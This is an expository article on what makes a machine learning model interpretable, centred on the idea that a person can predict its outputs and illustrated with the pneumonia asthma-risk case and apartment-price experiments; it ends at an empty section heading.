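# What counts as interpretable in a machine learning model: whether a person who inspects it can predict its behaviour

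## The definition: a person who inspects the model can predict what it will do

Under one widely used definition, a machine learning model is interpretable to the degree that a person who inspects it can predict its behaviour. However, the field has no settled definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas.

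The predictive definition is practical because anyone can test whether a model meets it. They can give a person the model and an input, ask what the output will be, and compare the answer with the actual output. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) likewise says that user studies can in principle falsify the claim that a human can correctly predict a given model's outputs on unseen inputs.

### Models, features and weights

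A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. A computer program fits the rule to examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes it by hand. In supervised learning, the most common setting, each example pairs an input with its correct output. The later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions models that predict a financial transaction's long-term return from its attributes, and models that give the probability that a CT scan shows a cancerous tumour. Training produces a model from a large collection of such pairs, and the model then gives outputs for inputs outside the collection.

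The variables in an input are its features, such as a patient's age, a flat's floor area, or whether an email contains a certain word. The number of features is the model's dimension. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts towards the output. Researchers usually divide their pairs at random into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back to measure its accuracy. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the model's outputs match the truth.

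A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each path ends at a leaf that stores an answer. A random forest combines many decision trees, trained on varied samples of the data, by averaging their answers or taking a vote. A neural network passes the features through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to that sum. Any of these models is a black box to a person when its workings are hidden from that person or too complex for them to follow.

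### How the definition came to be worded

The usual source for this definition is *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which is mainly about summarising large collections of images. The summaries show people typical examples, called prototypes, together with examples that the prototypes fail to represent, called criticisms. To measure whether the summaries helped, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results".

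In a small pilot by Kim and colleagues, four participants answered 21 questions each, the first three for practice. Each question showed six groups of animals within a species, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture to place in one of them. With prototypes and criticisms on display, participants placed 87.5% of the pictures correctly and took 1.37 minutes per question. With prototypes alone they placed 75% correctly and took 1.04 minutes, and with the full set of raw images they placed 56% correctly and took 1.86 minutes. Four people are too few to settle which display is best, but the results show that "correctly" and "efficiently" are separate demands, since the display with the most correct answers was not the fastest. Kim and colleagues scored answers against the group each picture really belonged to, so the pilot did not distinguish predicting the method's output from classifying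 the picture correctly. Later experiments had to separate the two.

The wording most people now quote comes from the chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, which credits Kim and colleagues with the idea that interpretability is "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Unlike their original definition, this version makes interpretability a matter of degree and leaves out speed. The chapter also gives a rival definition based on understanding the cause of a decision.

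Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the person must be "well-informed" and able to predict the model's outputs correctly and consistently. He also distinguishes a model's functionality, the calculations inside it, from its behaviour, the outputs that users can see. Under the predictive definition, the person inspects the functionality, or some account of it, and must then predict the behaviour. Somebody who has watched a spam filter for a year may predict its behaviour well without having inspected anything, so careful experiments subtract the success that people achieve without inspection.

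*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) states the definition more formally. For a model that decides whether a pictured digit is even, there are two ways to get from the picture to a verdict in words. One is to run the model and translate its output into "even" or "not even". The other is to translate the model's input features into words that mean something to the person, and let the person draw the conclusion. If both ways give the same verdict for every possible input, the model is completely interpretable for that person, and if they agree only for some inputs, it is partially interpretable. On this account interpretability is always relative to a user, so a model that is interpretable to a statistician may not be interpretable to the statistician's client. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero,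 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement but calls it "essential (but not enough)".

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

People have meant several things by a transparent model, one of which is that a person can work through it to predict what it will do. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency: one for the whole model, one for its parts, and one for the procedure that trained it.

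Simulatability is transparency of the whole model. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In a more practical sense, it is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's weights and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The predictive definition corresponds to this kind of transparency.

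Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying on this too heavily. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Someone who read that weight alone as a fact about vaccines would be mistaken, but could still use it with the other weights to compute the output correctly.

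Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton saw no such guarantee for modern neural networks. A person may understand a training procedure perfectly and still be unable to predict the resulting model's output for a particular case.

The scheme is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three kinds and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

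Simulatability can depend on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction, a distinction Lipton draws using decision trees. A tree can contain a very large number of questions, while any one input passes through only the few on its path. Such a tree is hard to simulate by the first measure, because nobody can hold it all in mind, but may be easy by the second. For a linear model the two measures roughly coincide, since every weight takes part in every prediction, except that weights whose features are zero can be skipped.

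Either way, how much size or work is "reasonable" remains a judgement. Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within "several orders of magnitude", but that is still a wide range, since a minute and a week are four orders of magnitude apart. He concludes that, wherever the threshold lies, no family of models is interpretable by nature, because a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree will be less transparent than a compact neural network.

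### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into experimental tasks. They define interpretability more loosely, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they complained that the field was judging it on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it".

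In forward simulation, a participant receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The explanation may be the model itself, printed on the page, or an account produced by another method. A prediction is marked correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. A rejected loan applicant does this when working out how to get a loan next time.

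Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, knew of no earlier measurement of counterfactual simulation for machine learning models. They changed the task by editing the input themselves and asking participants to predict the output for the edited input. This is easier to run on many people, because an experimenter can mark a predicted output at once, whereas edits invented by participants can vary widely. Most later work uses "counterfactual simulation" in this second sense, to mean predicting how the output will change when the input does.

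Doshi-Velez and Kim also graded tests by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real task with the model, such as doctors using it to make diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task, which allows lay participants, larger numbers and lower costs. Forward and counterfactual simulation are human-grounded tests. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a model by a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features with nonzero weight. The score is only as good as the earlier human experiments that linked the proxy to what people can do, so reporting a shallower tree does not by itself show that people can predict it better.

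In a newer practice that falls between these levels, language models do the guessing instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes this change to the difficulty of scaling controlled human studies, and cautions in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to do the guessing and relies on earlier evidence that its success correlates with human judgements of usefulness. These results may be informative, but the definition requires a person to make the predictions.

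### The definition as a score

Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on an input *x*, and *g*(*x*) for the person's guess at that output. Over *n* test inputs, the simulation score is

*S* = (number of inputs for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) bases its measure on the probability, over a test set, that a person's guess matches the model's output. The formula does not include the true answer, so a person who predicts every output of a bad model, including its mistakes, scores 1.

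A small example shows what goes into the number. Suppose a lender's model takes in three features of an applicant: years in the current job, missed payments in the past year, and savings counted in months of salary. The output is "approve" when

2 × years − 3 × missed payments + 1 × savings

comes to 5 or more, and "refuse" otherwise. An applicant with four years in the job, one missed payment and two months of savings gets 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, and the person answers "approve". That is forward simulation, and it took three multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison. Now suppose the same applicant had missed two payments. There is no need to start again. One more missed payment takes away 3, the total falls to 4, and the answer becomes "refuse". In the original form of the counterfactual task, the person would say how to reverse the refusal: the total is 1 short, so another month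 of savings would do it, or another half-year in the job. All of this is easy because each feature makes its contribution separately, and the same change has the same effect on everybody's total.

| Applicant | Years | Missed payments | Savings | Total | Model's output | Guess when ignoring savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | approve | approve |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | refuse | refuse |
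| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | approve | refuse |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | refuse | refuse |
| E | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 | approve | approve |

Someone who does the whole sum matches the model on all five applicants and scores 1. Someone in a hurry who leaves out savings because it has the smallest weight gets only applicant C wrong and scores 0.8. The scores differ because the two people used different methods to predict the same model.

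When a model's output is a number such as a price, few people will guess it exactly, so requiring an exact match is too strict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, therefore measured the gap between a person's guess and the model's prediction, with a small gap indicating good simulation. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, say that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. They showed people four possible outputs of a mathematical formula and counted how often people chose the right one. Random guessing yields 25% on their questions and 50% on a yes-or-no model, so scores from different experiments can't be compared without adjustment.

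Some researchers care more about the explanation than the model, so they compare two scores. Colin and colleagues divide the score of people who trained with explanations by the score of people who trained on the same examples without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* subtracts the second score from the first. If the scores are 80% and 60%, the ratio is 1.33 and the difference is 20 points. Neither figure measures how predictable the model is. If people can already predict a model perfectly from a handful of past outputs, no explanation can raise the score, and the ratio is at most 1.

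### What the score depends on

These numbers mean little until the experimenter has fixed several conditions, and the choice of conditions can make a model look more or less interpretable.

The choice of inputs has the most obvious effect on the score. If a lender's model refuses 95 applicants in 100, a person who has never seen it and always answers "refuse" will score 0.95 on a random draw. To prevent this, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, chose inputs so that half the outputs were positive and a small change to the input altered the output half the time. A subtler problem is that when a model is right nine times in ten, a person who ignores it and gives the true answer will match it nine times in ten. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that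 knowing the truth was no help. Even then, participants who had seen 16 worked examples but no explanations averaged about 63% on film reviews and 71% on records of personal income.

No experiment can try every input. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Experiments therefore have to use a sample. If a person guesses correctly on 90 out of 100 inputs, the score is 0.9 with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This result holds only for inputs like those in the sample, so a person who scores well on typical cases may mispredict the model's behaviour on a rare case that matters.

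Predicting one case is also different from knowing the whole model. Slack and colleagues call these local and global interpretability, and tested only the local kind. They give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check that the score was computed correctly, and to argue about how much it would change if some fact about the client were different. Neither task requires examining the rest of the model. The simulation score is an average over single cases, so someone could in principle work out each of a hundred answers from the printed weights and still be unable to say whom the model favours in general.

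Experimenters must also decide what participants may look at. LIME, which explains an output by fitting a small linear model around one input, includes the predicted probability in its explanation. Hase and Bansal point out that a participant who sees this probability for the input being tested only has to read off the answer. They kept the explained examples separate from the test examples, and Colin and colleagues removed explanations from the test phase altogether. But the test then measures what people have learned and remembered, while the lawyer in the example would be able to consult the model.

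How much calculation a person can do depends on the time and tools allowed. Given unlimited time and paper, a patient person could work through any fixed model, and every score would approach 1. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a decision at the bedside leaves little time to study an explanation, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours. Slack and colleagues allowed for work done "in their head or via a calculator". They presented a linear model as a worksheet with one line per feature. Participants multiplied each of five inputs by weights such as −0.26 and −0.09, added the results and a constant, and put the total through a formula that turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The answer was "yes" if that number exceeded 0.5. The instructions suggested typing the formula into a search engine. If calculators had been forbidden, the test would partly have measured mental arithmetic.

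Mittelstadt's version of the definition requires the person inspecting the model to be well informed. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect expertise to matter, since specialists group details into larger units and may prefer a bigger model that agrees with what they know. Many of the experiments do not recruit such people. Colin and colleagues drew 1,150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and assumed no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately chose laypeople because they are a large group among those who might use such models or be affected by them. Hase and Bansal come a little closer to the definition with 32 trained undergraduates, each of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

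Lay participants' scores show how well they could predict a model under the study's conditions, but may be too low or too high for the informed person the definition describes. Experts would probably do the arithmetic at least as well as lay people. But an expert in the subject also has firm views about the correct answer, and may predict what the model should output where a novice would follow the weights. Slack and colleagues trained their models on invented data to keep such knowledge out.

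## Accuracy is a separate measure: the pneumonia risk model

Accuracy compares a model's outputs with the truth, whereas interpretability compares a person's guesses with the model's outputs. If *y*(*x*) is the true answer for an input *x*, then accuracy over *n* test inputs is

*A* = (number of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)) / *n*.

This formula does not use a person's predictions, and the simulation score *S* does not use the true answers, so a model can do well on both measures, only one, or neither.

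Suppose a factory wants to know which of its pumps will break down within a year, and half of them will. One model is a single rule that a pump will break down if it has run for more than ten years. It is right for 90% of pumps, and anyone who reads the rule can predict its output for any pump. A second model always outputs "no breakdown". It is right for only half the pumps, but its output is just as easy to predict. A third model, a large neural network, takes in thousands of vibration readings and is right for 95% of pumps, but a person who inspects its weights can't follow the calculation or predict its output better than chance. If someone accidentally shuffles the outcomes in the records and retrains the network, it will be right only half the time and no easier to follow.

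| Model | Accuracy | Simulation score after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year rule | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always "no breakdown" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Neural network with shuffled records | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The constant model would pass any simulation test, so a high simulation score is not by itself a reason to use a model. Accuracy also doesn't determine how predictable a model is. In experiments, people have predicted some models much better than others that were equally accurate.

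### Agreement without inspection

The person in this example knows nothing about pumps. Someone who knows the subject will often give the same answers as an accurate model without having seen it, and we can calculate how often with simple arithmetic.

If a model and a person each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, they are both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Each question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong, which brings their total agreement to 82%. A person who inspects the model and then matches its answers 82% of the time has therefore given no evidence of learning anything from the inspection. Matching 91% of its answers would be a gain of 9 of the 18 percentage points available above that baseline.

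In general, if the model is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*, the baseline for a yes-or-no question is

*B* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When *p* is 0.5, *B* is 0.5 whatever *q* is. This is why Hase and Bansal's balanced inputs removed the advantage of knowing the truth.

It is convenient to assume that the person's errors and the model's are independent, but this is often false, because a case that is hard for the model may be hard for the person too. Suppose both always get the easy 80% of cases right, and each does no better than a coin toss on the hard 20%. Each is then right 90% of the time, and they agree on all the easy cases and half the hard ones, or 90% of the total. When both are 90% accurate, the baseline could be anything from 80%, if their errors never coincide, to 100%, if they always do. It is therefore better to measure the baseline than to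 calculate it. Experimenters can do this by asking people who have not seen the model to predict the same outputs.

### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites estimates that in 1994 treatment cost $7,517 for a patient in hospital and at most $421 for one at home.

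*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record gave 46 facts from the start of the patient's stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

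One kind was a set of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two examples. One rule classified patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level, and another classified patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. When the rules that applied to a patient conflicted, the program added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction and chose the prediction with the larger total.

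On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The two papers from the 1990s do not include this rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports it, and its first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original project.

The rule contradicted medical sense, but it described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. In the slides for a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The low death rate was thus partly a result of the treatment, yet the model was meant to help decide who should be treated. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatic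 patients home because of a low death rate that depended on intensive care.

### Why the test data could not reveal the danger

The researchers chose their test patients at random from the same hospital records as their training patients. The asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive treatment, and most had survived, so a low-risk output for them counted as correct.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die when they get intensive care and 30% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk matches the death rate in the test data. A model that gives them a 30% risk would be far more useful to a doctor deciding whether to send them home, but it would score badly on the test. Correcting the asthma rule would therefore tend to lower the measured accuracy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that the common measures of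 performance need only a model's predictions and the true labels. Neither of these showed what would have happened to these patients at home, which was the outcome that mattered here.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed that patients with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This was false for asthmatic patients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have exposed the error, but the researchers considered it unethical because it would probably have sent home some severely ill people who would have fared better in hospital.

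Measuring accuracy more carefully would not have helped either. Of the 4,352 test patients, 451 died, so a model that always predicts survival is right 89.6% of the time. When Ambrosino and colleagues gave both kinds of error equal weight, their rules were right 89.9% of the time, but those rules classed 98.9% of patients as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died.

Ambrosino and colleagues then penalised the rules 30 times as heavily for calling a dying patient low-risk as for calling a survivor high-risk. The new rules put only 35% of patients at low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. That was about the 1% death rate the clinicians wanted, although the rules were now right only 44.6% of the time. Most of their errors would have kept safe patients in hospital, which is expensive but much less dangerous than sending home patients who would die. The weighted measure suited the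 purpose better, but it still depended on who had survived in hospital, and most of the asthmatic patients had.

### What people found by reading the models

Somebody who reads in the model that asthma lowers the risk can predict, without looking at any patients, that adding asthma to a patient's record will lower the predicted risk. This is a simple counterfactual simulation, and a doctor can see at once that the change is in the wrong direction.

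The danger came to light because the model was decomposable, in Lipton's terms, meaning that its parts made sense on their own. Simulatability in the strict sense mattered little, since the reader did not need to simulate the whole model. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained 204 rules on average, far too many to keep in mind, and several could apply to the same patient.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They still decided against using the networks on patients because they had no good way to find out what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned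 that pregnancy lowers the risk.

They used logistic regression instead, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the pattern was a single negative weight, which a person could set to zero or make positive.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. In this model each feature has its own curve, the patient's value on each curve gives a score, and the scores are added to a baseline. They also included scores for pairs of features, shown as coloured maps. The model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs. A reader can work out the effect of a single term. For example, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score, and one point raises the risk for an otherwise average patient from about 10% to about 23%.

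The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was again earlier or more intensive treatment. The 1990s project had missed the latter two patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary on the website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the old neural network may have learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based model had learned no rules about them. People had found the asthma problem in the network by reading the rule-based model, which was trained on the same data, and this method could reveal only patterns the two models shared. The possibility of other undetected problems strengthens the case for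 the decision to hold the network back.

Inspecting the model also revealed a fault in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and when Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, the range that includes most healthy adults. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a zero for heart rate.

However, the curves do not show what causes death. Caruana and colleagues warn that some curves would change if someone added or removed a feature and retrained the model. A person may be able to predict the model's output from a curve and still draw the wrong medical conclusion from it.

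### How much accuracy the readable models gave up

The pneumonia studies mostly report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The two columns below cover different patients and outcomes, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

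| Model | Death or severe complications (2005 study) | Death in hospital (2015 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| If-then rules | 0.851 | – |
| Neural network, best version | 0.863 | – |
| Random forest | – | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | – | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features | – | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | – | 0.858 |

The largest gap in accuracy is between the neural network and logistic regression in the 2005 study, and Caruana and colleagues cite it as a wide margin. It probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when Cooper and colleagues trained it on 1,200 patients, but it did worse when they used all 1,601. They suggest that their procedure for choosing its features may have been at fault. In the same study, a model made of 35 rules scored within 0.012 of the neural network,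 a difference that was not statistically significant. The neural network averaged the outputs of ten networks, each with 15,104 weights.

The 1997 study used a different measure, the share of patients who died among those a model expected to survive. The eight models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, though one model used only nine features and ten fitted numbers while the neural network had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues calculated that establishing a real difference between logistic regression and another model would take at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some of the models.

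Small differences can still matter when a decision affects many people. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that each percentage-point drop in the admission rate for pneumonia patients in American emergency departments would save about $89 million a year. Their neural network recommended admitting 42.6% of the test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59.2%. But this compares the network with doctors' decisions, so we can't use it to work out how much of the saving a hospital would lose by using the 35 rules instead of the network.

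### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Many researchers expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by observing that the more accurate kinds of model are usually not intelligible, and Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave them top marks for prediction and a failing grade for interpretability. One reason to expect a trade-off is that accepting only models people can follow leaves fewer to choose from, and the best of a smaller collection can't fit the training data better than the best of a larger one that includes it. However, this reasoning can't be used to estimate how large the loss will be, and it applies only to the training data. On new data, a simpler model may do better because it has picked up less noise.

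In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin disputes the trade-off. She argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as the entries in a medical record, once researchers have prepared the data properly. One reason is that a dataset often allows many models of nearly the same accuracy, and a large collection of them is likely to include one that people can read. Another is that researchers who understand a model can find problems in the data, like the missing heart rates, fix them and train a better model. Her claim applies less easily to images or sound, where a single feature may be one pixel or one instant of a recording and means little by itself.

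In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton urges researchers to be careful about giving up predictive power for transparency. He asks them to make sure that the wish for transparency is justified and is not just a concession to institutions that distrust new methods. A transparent model may win doctors' confidence today but hold back improvements in health care.

The pneumonia researchers had good reason to give up accuracy, because they knew that their data came only from hospital patients and had already found one dangerous pattern that did not show up in the accuracy figures. The case for doing so is weaker where the test data closely resemble the conditions of use and errors do little harm, as when a shop forecasts next week's sales.

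*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests nine interpretable methods for predicting numbers and seven for answering yes-or-no questions. It uses 216 real tabular datasets, 137 for the first task and 79 for the second, and more than 700,000 training runs. Because it leaves out black boxes, it shows how much accuracy varies among interpretable models, but not whether, or how far, they fall short of black boxes.

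The choice of model mattered a good deal when the task was to predict a number. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the same family as Caruana's, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came next, along with two other methods that can fit curves. Ordinary linear models and decision trees ranked lowest. On yes-or-no questions, the boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other models' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking.

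Some comparisons within a family of models come closer to the question of a trade-off:

- Lasso, a method that removes features from a linear model, left far fewer weights and caused no significant loss of accuracy.
- Adding squares and products of features to a linear model improved its accuracy but produced many more terms to read.
- A method that searches for the best small decision tree gave much smaller trees than the usual method and only slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train.
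- Symbolic regression lost ground to its rivals on larger datasets. Its formulas stayed very short, and the benchmark's authors think that this strict preference for brevity kept it from capturing finer patterns.

The simpler models lost almost no accuracy in the first case, a little in the third, and more in the other two. For the comparison with black boxes, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues and calls it strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Like the work of Caruana and colleagues, that study focuses on additive models.

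An additive model can be readable without being easy to simulate. The 2026 benchmark classifies the explainable boosting machine as decomposable, and only decision trees and symbolic regression as simulatable. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and records of nearly 200,000 patients. Its AUC was 0.7833, practically the same as that of boosted trees (0.7835) and better than that of a random forest (0.7671). They could list the terms that contributed most to one patient's risk, and a doctor could make sense of each. But the model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to add up by hand in reasonable time to predict its output.

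## A linear model of apartment prices, shown with two features or eight

A model with 4,000 terms is too long to simulate by hand, but it is less obvious how few terms a person can handle, or whether people who can predict a model also use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined both questions in four experiments with 3,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

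Laypeople estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The first three experiments used four versions of the model, with either two features or eight, and with the weights either shown or hidden in a closed box. Every participant saw the same eight features of each apartment. Arrows showed which of them the model used, so even participants with a closed box knew what it took into account.

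### One price calculated both ways

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first fitted a model to sales from 2013 to 2015 using the two most predictive features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and rounded its weights. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For the eight-feature version, they kept those three numbers fixed and fitted weights for the other six features. They list both versions' predictions for 24 apartments, and the other six weights can be calculated from that list. Here is the calculation for one of the test apartments.

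| Feature | Value | Weight ($) | Contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Floor area (square feet) | 1,240 | 1,000 | 1,240,000 |
| Constant | – | – | −260,000 |
| **Price from two features** | | | **1,680,000** |
| Bedrooms | 2 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 | −25,000 | −112,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 | −200 | −2,800 |
| Maintenance fee ($) | 906 | −110 | −99,660 |
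| Miles to the subway | 0.178 | 100,000 | 17,800 |
| Miles to a school | 0.225 | 100,000 | 22,500 |
| **Price from eight features** | | | **1,685,340** |

Both totals round to $1.7 million, the apartment's sale price. The shorter sum takes two easy multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, while the longer one takes eight multiplications. Few people can do 906 × 110 in their heads and keep track of the rest.

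Some of the extra weights also look wrong. An additional room lowers the predicted price, and so does being closer to the subway. The room weight is negative because the model has separate weights for bedrooms and bathrooms, whose numbers tend to rise with the total number of rooms. Such a weight is misleading when read alone, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu.

The two versions were almost equally accurate, and each explained 82% of the variation in selling prices. The researchers chose ten practice apartments and ten typical test apartments for which both versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, and they showed participants only the rounded price. All four groups therefore saw the same predictions for these apartments, so any difference in behaviour between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

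### Predicting the model's prices

The first experiment recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each practice apartment, participants saw the model's price, made their own estimate and then learned the real selling price. The test used twelve new apartments, ten typical ones followed by two with odd layouts. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without any model.

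The simulation error is |*m* − *u*<sub>m</sub>|, where *m* is the model's price and *u*<sub>m</sub> is the participant's guess at that price. The deviation from the model is |*m* − *u*<sub>a</sub>|, where *u*<sub>a</sub> is the participant's own estimate of the selling price. The averages below cover the ten typical apartments.

| Version of the model | Participants | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error of own estimate |
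|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, closed box | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, closed box | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the visible two-feature model best, as the researchers had expected. Its advantage over the other three versions was too large to plausibly be chance (*t*(994) = −12.06, *p* < 0.001). The researchers had not expected the visible eight-feature model to come last, behind both black-box versions. They compared it with the other three after seeing the data, and that gap was also too large to plausibly be chance (*t*(994) = 7.96, *p* < 0.001).

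The baseline group saw the model as a closed box, without its weights. Compared with that group, people who saw the weights had an average error $74,000 lower when the model had two features and $22,000 higher when it had eight, even though a patient person with a calculator could have used the eight weights to predict the model's output perfectly.

On the ten typical apartments, someone who ignored the six extra features would have missed the eight-feature price by only about $32,000 on average, and by nothing after rounding. The extra terms are each large, but they mostly cancel out. A participant could not know this without doing the whole sum several times, and doing only part of it could produce a large error. For the apartment in the table, someone who stopped after adding the bedrooms would have been about $175,000 too high. This may be why participants who saw all eight weights made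 errors, but the experiment did not record how they reached their guesses.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. With two features, the simulation error was $12,000 for the visible model and $20,000 for the closed box. With eight features, it was $26,000 for the visible model and $22,000 for the closed box. The order was the same as before, and the visible two-feature model was again clearly the easiest to predict (*t*(594) = −10.41, *p* < 0.001).

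### Following the model's advice

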